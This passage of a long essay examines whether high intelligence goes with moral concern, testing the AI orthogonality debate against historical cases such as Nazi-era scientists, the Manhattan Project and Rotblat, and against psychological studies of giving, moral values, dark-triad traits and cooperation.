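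The two remaining names come from Armstrong's short list of scientists who did real evil. The mathematician Oswald Teichmüller founded a branch of mathematics that still carries his name, through his work on how one curved surface can be deformed into another. He was only 30 when he died on the Eastern Front in 1943. He was also a committed Nazi. As a student at Göttingen in 1933, he led a boycott of lectures by Edmund Landau, an eminent number theorist, because Landau was Jewish.

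Landau never lectured there again, so the harm was real, and Teichmüller wanted it, out of either malice or fanatical conviction. His mathematics harmed nobody. His case therefore shows that a superb mathematician can hold vile political beliefs, but it is not evidence about whether one can disregard the effects of his own research.

Shirō Ishii was an army doctor who ran Unit 731 in occupied Manchuria, where his staff infected prisoners with plague and other diseases and dissected some of them alive to develop biological weapons. The research itself was the harm, and he knew all about it because he had ordered it. It is difficult to say whether he enjoyed it or merely treated the prisoners as laboratory material. If the latter, he would have been closer to indifference than Teichmüller ever was. But the possibility claim also requires proof of high ability, and Ishii provides little. He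 was good at winning money from the army and using it to build a large organisation, but his reputation as a scientist rests largely on the scale of what he was willing to do to people. Researchers who refused to do the same were not necessarily less brilliant.

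## What individual cases can prove, and the argument from the Second World War

If the verdict on von Braun is right, his case establishes the possibility claim and refutes the guarantee claim, at least at his level of ability. The verdict may be wrong, but several doubtful cases together give stronger support than one. Suppose a historian is 80 per cent confident that von Braun was indifferent to the prisoners and 60 per cent confident that Midgley was indifferent to his workers. If the two errors would be independent, the chance that both verdicts are wrong is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of these very able men was indifferent. The errors would not be independent if, for example, the tenfold test were a poor guide to what people care about.

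Collecting more cases does not strengthen the tendency claim in this way, because a list of indifferent geniuses leaves out able people who cared about the consequences of their work and ordinary people who were indifferent.

### How history selects its cases

Famous cases are weaker evidence than a few cases chosen at random, because scientists become notorious only if somebody gives them the means to do great harm. Suppose there are 10,000 scientists, of whom 1,000 are brilliant, and that one in ten in both groups is indifferent to the effects of their work. A government then offers a project that could kill many people to 5 per cent of the brilliant scientists and 0.1 per cent of the others. On average, the offer reaches 5 brilliant, indifferent scientists (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05) and 0.9 ordinary, indifferent ones (9,000 × 0.1 × 0.001). If they all accept, a later book about heartless scientists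 will contain more than five brilliant ones for every ordinary one. Its readers may well conclude that brilliance makes people heartless, although ability and concern are unrelated in this example.

Refusals also make indifference look more common among brilliant scientists than it is. If half of those who care turn the project down, 22.5 of them accept it on average, alongside the 5 who are indifferent. Indifferent people then make up 18 per cent of the brilliant scientists on such projects, but only 10 per cent of brilliant scientists overall. In harmless fields, indifference is harder to notice, and a number theorist who cares nothing for other people can work for fifty years without anyone finding out.

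Private doubts often leave no trace, as nearly happened with Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. According to *Rotblat Account*, when he asked to leave on grounds of conscience in late 1944, the intelligence chief produced a thick dossier accusing him of spying for the Soviet Union. Rotblat easily refuted it, but the chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons for going. He and his superior, James Chadwick, agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. On the way home he lost the box that held his research notes and letters, and nobody ever found it. Without the account he wrote some forty years later, historians might know only the cover story.

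Other scientists may have had similar doubts and never recorded them. Those whose work became notorious had a motive to invent doubts afterwards, so neither silence nor a memoir is reliable evidence of whether a scientist had doubts at the time.

### Aaronson's argument

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers a much larger set of people in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), written while he was working on safety at OpenAI. He argues that first-rate scientists such as Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert found Hitler's ideology contemptible from beginning to end. He says the Nazis with doctorates and professorships were mostly "mediocrities, second-raters full of resentment for their first-rate colleagues", and the Allies had nearly everyone else, from Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi to Alan Turing. Aaronson concludes that the more moral side won partly because its morality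 attracted the smarter and more thoughtful people, and he calls this perhaps his best reason for optimism.

Aaronson also calls the war a test of the orthogonality thesis. But Bostrom claims only that brilliant minds with terrible goals are possible, and the war could not have tested that. Aaronson grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but he thinks separating intelligence from goals that far takes effort. He calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" because he thinks the angle between them is less than a right angle. His argument is therefore about a tendency, which single counterexamples cannot refute.

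In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung defends the orthogonality thesis on other grounds, but agrees that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. He adds that most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike large parts of the population, and that their intellect therefore seems to have helped them gain moral insight. But the history is more mixed than either Dung or Aaronson suggests.

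### What the leading scientists did

The best evidence for Aaronson comes from August 1934, when Hitler was about to hold a plebiscite on combining the offices of president and chancellor under him. The physicist Johannes Stark invited his fellow Nobel laureates to sign a public declaration of support. Todorov reports in *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* that Planck, Werner Heisenberg, Max von Laue and Walther Nernst all refused. They said that science and politics should not mix, a reason that would have applied equally to a declaration against Hitler.

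Max Planck and Max von Laue tried to help their Jewish colleagues in private. At 75, Planck went to see Hitler and argued that Jewish scientists could be good Germans, citing Fritz Haber's help with gas warfare. Hitler became so angry that Planck had to leave. Laue is said to have avoided the Nazi salute by always carrying something when he went out. But when Einstein announced from the United States in March 1933 that he would not live in a country that persecuted people for their views, Laue wrote to warn him that the regime held nearly all German academics responsible for Einstein's political acts.

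Dung's statement that the outstanding researchers spoke out fits Einstein much better than it fits those who stayed in Germany. Deichmann finds in *The expulsion of Jewish chemists and biochemists from academia in Nazi Germany* that nobody reacted publicly to the dismissals of 1933. In the nineteenth century, liberal scholars, including prominent chemists, had opposed anti-Jewish campaigns at German universities.

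Planck also helped the regime in small ways. *„Arisierung“, Nazifizierung und Militarisierung*, Walther's study of the Prussian Academy of Sciences under Hitler, describes a circular of March 1938 about an edition of the mathematician Karl Weierstrass's works. Ludwig Bieberbach, another mathematician, wrote on it that he was surprised to find Jews still sitting on the academy's commissions. Planck added that he would deal with the matter. Issai Schur, the Jewish member in question, had to initial the same sheet, and left the commission in April. Later that year the education minister asked the academy to suggest that its remaining Jewish members resign, and Planck passed the request on to them in a private letter.

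Planck may well have found all this contemptible, as Aaronson says. Todorov defends men like him by arguing that they had to keep their posts to stop Stark and his allies from taking over German physics, and so had to decide every day how far to compromise. This is a serious defence, and it makes it unlikely that Planck was indifferent. It also means that his moral judgement, however sound, had little effect on what the regime did to his colleagues.

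### Whether the academic Nazis were second-rate

Stark was an accomplished physicist, as was Philipp Lenard, one of the four scientists on Armstrong's list of those who did real evil. Both had won the Nobel Prize in Physics for experimental work. They campaigned for an "Aryan physics" that would drive out relativity and quantum mechanics, and Todorov describes the campaign as partly a bid for personal influence. According to *General relativity and the growth of a sub-discipline "gravitation"* (2016), a history of German research in the field, the opponents of Einstein's theories placed Nazi sympathisers in several professorships, including the Munich chair of Arnold Sommerfeld, Heisenberg's former teacher.

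Aaronson could reply that Lenard and Stark were bitter about theorists who had overtaken them. Such bitterness fits the resentment he describes, but it doesn't make them second-raters. If a physicist's politics count as evidence that his physics was poor, no case could disprove the claim.

Aaronson names two exceptions, Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan. Heisenberg led Germany's wartime uranium programme but never joined the Nazi party or any of its affiliated organisations. Jordan is a much clearer exception. At 22 he worked with Max Born on the mathematics of the new quantum mechanics. *Physicists in times of war* describes the aggressive nationalist articles he published under a pseudonym in the late 1920s, before the Nazis could reward him. He later joined the party and tried to persuade its leaders that modern physics was the best antidote to Bolshevik materialism. The party gave him nothing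 for his loyalty, and he spent most of the period isolated at the small university of Rostock. His support for the Nazis is not explained by resentment of abler colleagues, and career advantage is a poor explanation for it.

Bieberbach also belongs on the list. He had held a Berlin chair since 1921 and a seat in the academy since 1924, and he and Schur published a paper together in 1928. Before he complained about Jews on the commissions, he had already worked as dean in the uniform of the SA, the Nazi stormtroopers.

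Exceptions can't show how common such people were, and the available counts are only partly useful. Todorov cites figures that 56 per cent of German nuclear physicists were Nazi Party members and 72 per cent took part in some Nazi organisation. A review on the history website PHDN, citing a book by Deichmann, puts party membership at 53.2 per cent in a sample of biologists who remained in Germany. The historian Michael Grüttner, quoted in Groß's study of university dentists, guesses from his own impressions that about two thirds of all university teachers had joined by 1945. Party membership was therefore common among German scientists and not confined to a resentful fringe.

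Aaronson's argument depends on comparing first-rate scientists with the rest, and none of these figures does that. The refusals of 1934 come closest. If Lenard is counted with Stark, two eminent physicists backed Hitler and four would not endorse him, whereas a majority of nuclear physicists in general were party members. This gives Aaronson some support, but six people is a very small sample, and declining to sign a declaration is not the same as declining to join the party.

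Party membership is also a poor measure of belief. Kiel University writes of its own professors that the authorities assessed candidates' political views and that joining the party could advance a career. The PHDN review likewise gives professional advancement as the usual reason biologists joined. Harvard Gazette's *Who joined the Nazi Party* (2026) reports research suggesting that people who joined before 1933 were more committed, while later members were probably responding to social pressure and a changed political climate. A professor who joined for promotion in 1937 may not have believed in the cause at all, and his membership does not show whether he was indifferent to what it did to his colleagues.

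Luis Bosshart and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The ‘Ordinary Men’ of the Nazi Party* (2026), found that members of the SS were younger, more educated and more fanatical than the wider Nazi Party membership. They measured fanaticism by whether people wore Nazi insignia in their membership portraits. Well-educated people are not necessarily first-rate scientists, and the SS members may have had more schooling simply because they were younger. Still, the result makes it harder to cite the war as evidence that education protects people from bad causes.

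### Why the scientists left

Aaronson says that the more moral side attracted the abler people, but German law expelled many of them. In April 1933 the new government passed a civil service law that removed Jews and political opponents from public posts, including university chairs. One Jewish grandparent was enough to make a person "non-Aryan". Walther notes that in Berlin the law affected few left-wingers and many "non-Aryans". It at first exempted those who had been in post before 1914 or had fought in the First World War, but in 1935 the ministry removed them too.

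Edward Hartshorne, an American sociologist, published the fullest early count of the dismissals in 1937. His corrected figures show that German universities had dismissed 939 of their 5,752 teachers, or 16.3 per cent, by April 1936. Later historians overlooked the corrections, but Grüttner and Kinas restored them in their study of the expulsions, *Die Vertreibung von Wissenschaftlern aus den deutschen Universitäten 1933–1945* (2007). They also checked his figures for four universities against the archives and found 385 dismissals where Hartshorne had 386.

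| University | Teachers, winter 1932/33 | Dismissed by April 1936 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 746 | 242 | 32.4% |
| Frankfurt | 334 | 108 | 32.3% |
| Göttingen | 238 | 45 | 18.9% |
| Munich | 387 | 32 | 8.3% |
| Tübingen | 185 | 3 | 1.6% |

The dismissal rate in Frankfurt was about twenty times that in Tübingen. Grüttner and Kinas take such differences as a sign of how willing each university had been, before 1933, to appoint people whom the academic world treated as outsiders. A university that had hired hardly any Jews had few people to dismiss, so the rates don't measure the moral insight of the professors.

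The same history may explain why the people who left were so good. Minnesota Daily, a student newspaper, quotes Deichmann as finding that émigré scientists were on the whole more successful than those who stayed. Aaronson would expect that, but discrimination by German universities could have produced the same result. If a faculty appoints outsiders only when they are clearly better than the other candidates, its outsiders will be more able on average than their colleagues. If a government then expels them, the émigrés will be more successful than those who remain, even if ability and moral insight are unrelated.

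A fairer test would include only people who were free to stay, and there are few of them. Todorov gives two examples, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger and the mathematician Hermann Weyl. The regime did not threaten either man personally, although Weyl's wife was Jewish. Both gave health and working conditions as their reasons for leaving. Einstein resigned from the Prussian Academy in March 1933 in open protest at conditions in Germany. He showed moral insight, but he also had more to fear than most, and the ministry was already reviewing his membership.

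Most biologists stayed in Nazi Germany, and many prospered. Times Higher Education's *Unseeded players*, a review of Deichmann's book, reports that the regime dismissed at most 13 per cent of them, and that funding for the rest rose sharply and still depended largely on scientific quality. An able biologist with no Jewish relatives could do very well under Hitler, and there is little sign that such people left because the other side was morally better.

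The outcome of the war adds almost no evidence. It is a single event with many causes, and the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union, whose soldiers, as Rotblat recalled, were dying by the thousands every day to hold down the German army. Germany's loss of so many physicists may well have helped the Allies build the bomb first. But this shows that it is a serious mistake for a country to persecute its own scientists, which would be true even if brilliant people were no kinder than anyone else.

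### Choosing a side and weighing one's own work

Even if every first-rate scientist had rejected Hitler, this would show only that they could recognise a monstrous government. A person can do that and still be indifferent to the consequences of their own work. Todorov quotes Heisenberg's biographer David Cassidy as wishing that more academics in early 1933 had followed the examples of Einstein, James Franck and Haber, but Haber had given a party after the gas attack at Ypres.

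The scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, chose the better side. Many joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their attempt, and anyone who was building the bomb only to deter Hitler should have stopped, but the work went on. Jonas and Marta, the two invented chemists, also lost their original justification when the famine that the pesticide was meant to address did not come.

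Rotblat did stop work and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In the obituary *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. His doubts had grown since March, when General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Bohr had also warned him of a nuclear arms race.

Rotblat asked his colleagues, both before he left and long afterward, why they stayed. The reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the calculations were right before joining any debate about using the bomb. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these scientists had a social conscience, but that they were a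 minority. In his view, most of the scientists "were not bothered by moral scruples" and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

If Rotblat was right, most of the people Aaronson counts on his side came close to indifference about the most destructive weapon yet built. But he was judging colleagues who had made a different choice from his own, and he did so decades later and without a survey. People can also leave a decision to others and still care how it turns out, as Fieser's late appeal against napalm showed. Those who accepted the argument about Japan had a new reason to continue, so they were acting from conviction. Curiosity is the most worrying answer because the victims play no part in it, although people who put off a moral question may still mean to return to it.

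Some did return to it, or had never left it. In the summer of 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard, who was still on the project, organised a petition about the use of the bomb. Physics Today describes how this petition and an earlier appeal went unheeded. It also describes how, after the bombs fell on Japan, many scientists formed groups that merged into the Federation of American Scientists and campaigned for international control of nuclear energy. Holdren's remark that only one man left on moral grounds therefore understates how many were concerned, although most of them acted on that concern only after the bombs had been dropped.

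Rotblat's conduct changed several times while his ability as a physicist stayed much the same. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he says that he first thought of an atomic bomb in February 1939 and tried to put it out of his mind, because he believed a pure scientist had no business making weapons of mass destruction. He went to Los Alamos because he feared what German scientists might do. After leaving, he switched to medical physics so that he could decide how others would apply his work, and he spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. Looking back after forty years, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

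## Whether more intelligent people show more moral concern

Psychologists and economists have used large samples of ordinary people to test whether more intelligent people tend to care more about others. They compare intelligence test scores with how people behave, what they say they value, how callous they are and how they judge moral dilemmas. Nearly all of this research measures general intelligence rather than ability in a narrow domain, and most of the links it finds are weak.

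### Giving, voting and cars in Sweden

Elinder and Erixson (2025), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, matched the test scores of 1.2 million people, nearly all of them men, with official records of what they did decades later. The scores came from Swedish military enlistment, which tested logical, verbal, spatial and technical ability. More than nine in ten young Swedish men went through it between 1969 and 1997, and they had a reason to try hard because better scores led to more attractive postings.

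The two economists counted a man as a giver if he made at least one gift of 200 kronor, about $20, to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015. The charities reported these gifts to the tax agency, so the count did not rely on self-reports. The electoral rolls showed who voted in the 2009 European Parliament election. The vehicle register showed whose household owned a car that could run on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity.

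Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* reports that people one standard deviation higher in intelligence, about 15 IQ points, were 40 per cent more likely to give, 31 per cent more likely to vote and 14 per cent more likely to have an eco-friendly car. These are relative changes. In an earlier working paper, Elinder and Erixson also give the changes in percentage points, though two of the three relative figures differ by a point. Dividing the percentage-point changes by the relative changes gives the approximate base rates.

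| Behaviour | Base rate | Change per standard deviation | Relative change | Relative change within twin pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | about 17% | 7.1 points | 41% | 26% |
| Voted | about 43% | 12.8 points | 30% | 11% |
| Had an eco-friendly car | about 12% | 1.7 points | 14% | 13% |

About 17 out of 100 men of average ability gave, compared with about 24 out of 100 men one standard deviation above average. The tax agency still recorded no giving by most of the men in the higher-ability group.

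The same figures can be turned into correlations, which makes them easier to compare with other studies. The ability score has a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation is the change in points divided by the standard deviation of the behaviour, which for a yes-or-no behaviour with base rate p is √(p(1 − p)). For giving this is

0.071 / √(0.17 × 0.83) = 0.19.

For voting it is about 0.26, and for cars about 0.05.

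Abler men may also have grown up in homes where people gave and voted more, and that would produce a correlation even if intelligence itself made no difference. Elinder and Erixson therefore compared twin brothers. Their model for brother i in pair j is

y = α + βC + γP + δ + ε,

where y is the behaviour, C the brother's ability score, P his score on a personality assessment at enlistment, δ everything the two brothers share, and ε chance. If you subtract one brother's equation from the other's, δ disappears, since it is the same for both. A generous upbringing raises y for both of them and so cannot explain why the abler brother gives more often. What is left is β, the difference in behaviour that goes with the difference in ability.

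Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports that the published comparison used 5,786 pairs of male twins and that shared background explained about half of the original association. That figure is an average of rather different results. In the working paper, the association with giving fell by a little over a third and the association with voting by nearly two thirds. The association with eco-friendly cars hardly changed, but it was already weak, and in the published version it was no longer statistically significant.

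Comparing twins does not rule out every other explanation. The sample includes fraternal twins, who differ in their genes, and a childhood illness might lower one brother's test score and also make him less likely to vote. If a brother had a bad day at enlistment, his score would create a false difference in ability between the twins, but correcting for such errors barely changed the results.

More intelligent people could give more without caring more about others. Elinder and Erixson mention the theory that more intelligent people understand other people's needs better. They also mention theories that such people can more easily earn back what they give, that generosity advertises their abilities, and that they are quicker to see how a favour may be returned. Income did not explain the results, which counts against the idea that they give more because they can better afford to. The registers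 don't measure empathy, so they cannot show whether the more intelligent men felt more for the people they helped.

The behaviours also require little sacrifice. A gift of $20 in four years is enough to count as a giver, and voting takes an hour. People buy cars for many reasons, and Elinder and Erixson claim only that all three behaviours are partly prosocial. In a smaller group of 581 men who answered survey questions about altruism, altruism scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability. This agrees with the official records, though the men were describing themselves.

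Scores on the logical and verbal tests were more strongly associated with giving, voting and cars than scores on the spatial and technical tests were. All four associations were positive, but the weaker ones were for the abilities that an engineer such as a rocket designer seems most likely to have in abundance.

Other researchers have found no link. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to charitable behavior?*, asked 662 people how much money they had given in the past year and how many hours they had volunteered in the past three months. The correlations with IQ were 0.01 for money and −0.06 for time. Given the sample size, the true correlation for money probably lies between about −0.07 and 0.09, below the Swedish figure of 0.19. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. A few very large gifts can strongly affect a correlation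 based on dollar amounts, while the Swedish measure treats $20 and $20,000 alike.

Laboratory results are mixed. In a dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger. Elinder and Erixson list experiments with this and similar games in which more intelligent players gave less, and others in which they gave more or the same. The Swedish records deserve more weight because they cover real behaviour in almost a whole male population. They support a modest positive link between intelligence and moral concern, at least for small acts of public spirit.

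### What people say they value

Questionnaires about moral values give less hopeful results. Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, tested 1,320 people in two studies. They used the theory that moral judgement rests on six intuitive "foundations". Care and equality protect individuals, while proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity hold groups together.

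*People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies. In one, 463 people filled in the moral questionnaire and took verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning tests about two weeks later. In the other, 857 people did both in one session, and the researchers had published their hypotheses in advance. They had considered four possibilities, which were that intelligence might strengthen every moral foundation, weaken every one, make no difference, or strengthen care and equality while weakening the rest.

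Higher intelligence went with weaker endorsement of all six moral foundations. The coefficients in the two studies were −0.24 and −0.25 for the group-binding foundations, and −0.19 and −0.18 for care and equality together. These figures come from statistical models that estimate the traits behind the answers, and such models usually give larger figures than a plain correlation between test scores. But the results are nearly identical in the two samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

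An Australian study with a much larger sample seems to contradict them. Jeromy Anglim and Andrew Marty gave 15,522 adults intelligence tests and a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that higher scores were weakly associated with more emphasis on benevolence (helping others) and universalism (understanding and tolerance), and less on security, tradition and conformity.

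Both results can be true, because the two questionnaires measure different things. In the British studies, a person's care score depends on how strongly they endorse care, not on their ratings of the other foundations. Researchers who use Schwartz's questionnaire usually subtract each person's average rating from their scores, so that the benevolence score reflects how much the person values benevolence compared with everything else. Suppose one respondent rates care at 4.0 and loyalty at 2.0, and another rates care at 4.4 and loyalty at 4.0. The second endorses care more strongly, but care is 1.0 above the first respondent's average of 3.0 and only 0.2 above the second's average of 4.2.

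If Anglim and Marty scored the answers in the usual way, people with higher ability could appear both less committed to care and more inclined to put it ahead of other values. The British figures fit this reading fairly well, since higher ability was associated with a smaller drop in care and equality than in the group-binding foundations.

The way people answer questionnaires may also partly explain the British result. Some people readily agree with almost any sweeping statement, while others look for exceptions. If more intelligent people tend to look for exceptions, they will score lower on all six foundations, even if they are just as troubled by seeing someone in pain. Zakharin and Bates prefer the explanation that analytic thinking weakens moral intuitions. Their data fit both explanations, but cannot show whether intelligence causes the difference.

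Self-descriptions are an uncertain guide to behaviour. *Dual-Processing Altruism* reports no significant correlation between people's accounts of their everyday altruism and their behaviour in laboratory experiments. Babić Čikeš and Tomašić Humer (2023), in *Ability and Trait Emotional Intelligence*, tested how well 331 students understood emotions and also asked them to rate this ability themselves. The ratings correlated with the students' self-reported prosocial behaviour, but the test scores did not. People who think well of themselves may simply have said so on both questionnaires.

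What people learn appears to matter more for their values than how quickly they reason. In the Australian data, only crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill gained through education and experience, was linked to benevolence and universalism. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was linked only to lower concern for security and tradition. *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026) describes a similar pattern. People who scored well as children held more socially progressive attitudes as adults, but this depended heavily on whether they had gone to college. Progressive attitudes are not the same as concern for others. Still, if the link with benevolence also comes from schooling, a brilliant person whose education never touched on the welfare of others should not be expected to value it more.

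### Callous traits

Psychologists have also studied whether clever people are unusually ruthless. They use the name "dark triad" for three traits: psychopathy, which combines a lack of empathy and remorse with impulsive and antisocial behaviour; Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others without firm moral standards; and narcissism, a sense of superiority and a wish to dominate. People who score high on these traits tend to disregard the interests of others, which is close to indifference.

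O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) compared two hypotheses in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that very intelligent people are more exploitative, perhaps because they can more easily avoid the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they can't succeed in more respectable ways. The researchers combined 48 samples with 10,313 people, leaving out prisoners, psychiatric patients and young children. The average correlations between intelligence and the Dark Triad traits ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, and none differed significantly from zero, which supports neither hypothesis.

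Results varied between samples more than chance would explain. For example, the correlation between Machiavellianism and intelligence was slightly positive among students (0.08) and slightly negative among other adults (−0.04). O'Boyle and colleagues suspected that the link might be stronger in some jobs, especially those where success depends on handling people, but they had no data to test this.

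Michels (2021), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, repeated the analysis with 143 studies and did not exclude prisoners. The correlation with intelligence was 0.02 for both Machiavellianism and narcissism. For psychopathy, it was −0.075, based on 34,253 people. This is statistically reliable but tiny, as intelligence accounts for only about 0.6 per cent of the variation in psychopathy (the square of the correlation).

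Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) had already reviewed much of the same evidence in *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*. They found a pooled correlation with intelligence of −0.07 for psychopathy and −0.13 for antisocial personality disorder, a psychiatric diagnosis based largely on persistent rule-breaking.

The slightly lower psychopathy scores of more intelligent people do not show that they are kinder. Michels found the negative link in the part of psychopathy that covers impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and crime. The tendency to manipulate people with superficial charm was unrelated to intelligence. Many psychopathy tests also count a criminal record towards the score, and less intelligent people are more likely to have one. An engineer who plans carefully and breaks no laws would score low on impulsiveness and crime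 even if he cared nothing for the people his work harmed.

One result in Michels's study suggests that ability does make a difference. Seven research teams supplied their original data, and in the combined set of 966 people the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was −0.32, although most of the separate sets gave about −0.1. Michels suggests that each set may have covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship. But combining different groups can also create a correlation. If one group came from a prison with low average IQ and high average psychopathy, and another had higher IQ and lower psychopathy on average, pooling them would make the link look stronger than it was in either. Michels considers the analysis of more than a hundred studies more credible than the one based on seven, which seems right.

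The questionnaires and checklists mostly concern how someone treats people in ordinary life. Fritz Haber was distraught when an accident killed a young colleague, then argued for a weapon that would kill soldiers he had never met. A test of whether he was cold towards his friends would not have measured his concern for those soldiers.

### Dilemmas and repeated games

More intelligent people might at least be expected to think more carefully about consequences. Psychologists test this with sacrificial dilemmas, in which you can save several people by killing one, for instance by pushing a man in front of a runaway tram. Someone who judges by consequences alone will approve of the killing because it saves more lives than it takes. According to a widely used theory, such judgements come from slow, deliberate reasoning, so more intelligent people should make them more often.

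Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, found in three studies that intelligence was unrelated to whether people favoured the consequentialist answer. Earlier researchers had found that people who engage more in deliberate thinking favour that answer more. A person's inclination to think things through therefore seems to matter more here than their intelligence.

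The dilemmas measure concern poorly, however, because people who care a great deal about the five lives and people who are not bothered by killing a stranger can both choose to push the man. Even if Bostyn and colleagues had found a link between intelligence and these judgements, it would have been hard to interpret.

*Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a critical review of research since 1941, identifies problems in the way many researchers chose participants and assessed their intelligence. Researchers also disagree about what moral development is. Some study reasoning, some behaviour and some emotion, and results about one may not hold for the others.

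The review borrows the word "mindware" for the concepts and rules that people learn to think with. In one of its examples, 2 people in 10,000 have a disease, and a test detects almost every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. About 500 healthy people will test positive alongside the 2 who are ill, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 in 250 chance of having the disease. Most people guess a far higher chance, because nobody has taught them to consider how rare the disease is.

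Moral thinking may have similar gaps. The review describes Mac, a young man in a juvenile corrections centre who shouted at a staff member when she tried to inspect his bag, which held irreplaceable photographs of his grandmother. Other residents understood why he was upset, but pointed out that he had not considered her position or the centre's need for rules. Nothing in the story suggests that Mac lacked the intelligence to see this, but he needed other people to point it out. A scientist could have the same gap and still be excellent at chemistry.

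In repeated games, intelligence can easily look like concern. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. If they play only once, a selfish player should defect, because defecting earns more points whatever the other player does.

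Now suppose that after every round there is a 75 per cent chance of another, and that the other player cooperates until someone defects and then always defects. The game lasts 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 rounds on average. A player who always cooperates can expect 4 × 3 = 12 points. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + 3 × 1 = 8. A player who cares nothing for the other will therefore cooperate, provided he can work this out. If the chance of another round were only 25 per cent, cooperating would earn an average of 4 points and defecting about 5.3, so the same player would defect.

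The experimental evidence fits this calculation. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites an analysis of repeated prisoner's dilemmas at several American colleges, which found that cooperation was 5 to 8 per cent higher for every 100 points on a college's average score on the SAT, an admissions test that roughly measures ability. But one of the studies that Elinder and Erixson cite found that intelligent people defected more when the game had only one round. Concern for the other player would favour cooperation in both versions, whereas good strategy favours it only when more rounds will follow. The comparison is imperfect because the analysis of repeated games compared colleges, not individuals.

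Economists have tried to separate intelligence from kindness in such games. In Heidelberg University's *Is it all a question of intelligence?* (2019), Andis Sofianos describes how he and his colleagues grouped people by high or lower intelligence, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and measured how the members of each group dealt with one another. This design can show which traits go with cooperation, but not whether an intelligent group cooperates out of concern, because its members might be making the calculation described above.

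Trust raises a similar problem. PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting but early hardship cuts this benefit* covers research by Dawson, who found that more intelligent people were more likely to trust others, but that the link was only about half as strong among people with disadvantaged childhoods. According to University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life*, the link was also weaker in poorer countries, and people in harsh surroundings may have fewer chances to learn that trusting others is worthwhile. Trust is therefore partly a prediction about how other people will behave. Predicting this accurately helps people cooperate, but con artists also need to do it to deceive their victims.

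### What a modest correlation allows

Suppose the studies that found a positive link are right, and ability and concern have a correlation of 0.2, close to the Swedish figure for giving. Suppose also that both follow a bell curve, so about 16 per cent of the population are more than one standard deviation below the mean in concern. People who are *a* standard deviations above the mean in ability will then average *r* × *a* standard deviations above the mean in concern, where *r* is the correlation. Their concern varies around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).

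With a correlation of 0.2, people three standard deviations above the mean in ability, with IQs of about 145, would average 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in concern. The standard deviation within this group would be √(1 − 0.04) = 0.98, almost the same as in the whole population. The population mean would be 0.6 / 0.98 = 0.61 of the group's standard deviations below the group's average, so on a bell curve 27 per cent of the group would show less concern than the population mean. A point one standard deviation below the population mean would be 1.6 / 0.98 = 1.63 of the group's standard deviations below its average, and 5 per cent of the group would fall below that point.

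| Correlation | Average concern of people at +3 in ability | Share below the population mean | Share more than one standard deviation below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.6 | 73% | 34% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 38% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 27% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4% | 0.2% |

A correlation of 0.5 would make a large difference, but none of the large studies found one close to that. The row with a negative correlation shows what would follow if the British questionnaires measured concern correctly.

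These percentages matter most when one person can do a lot of harm. A laboratory that picks 20 people at this level of ability without considering their character has about a 65 per cent chance of hiring at least one who is more than one standard deviation below the mean in concern if the correlation is 0.2, and about a 4 per cent chance if it is 0.5. Someone that far below the mean is not necessarily indifferent, because nobody knows where on such a scale the weight given to harm becomes "little or none".

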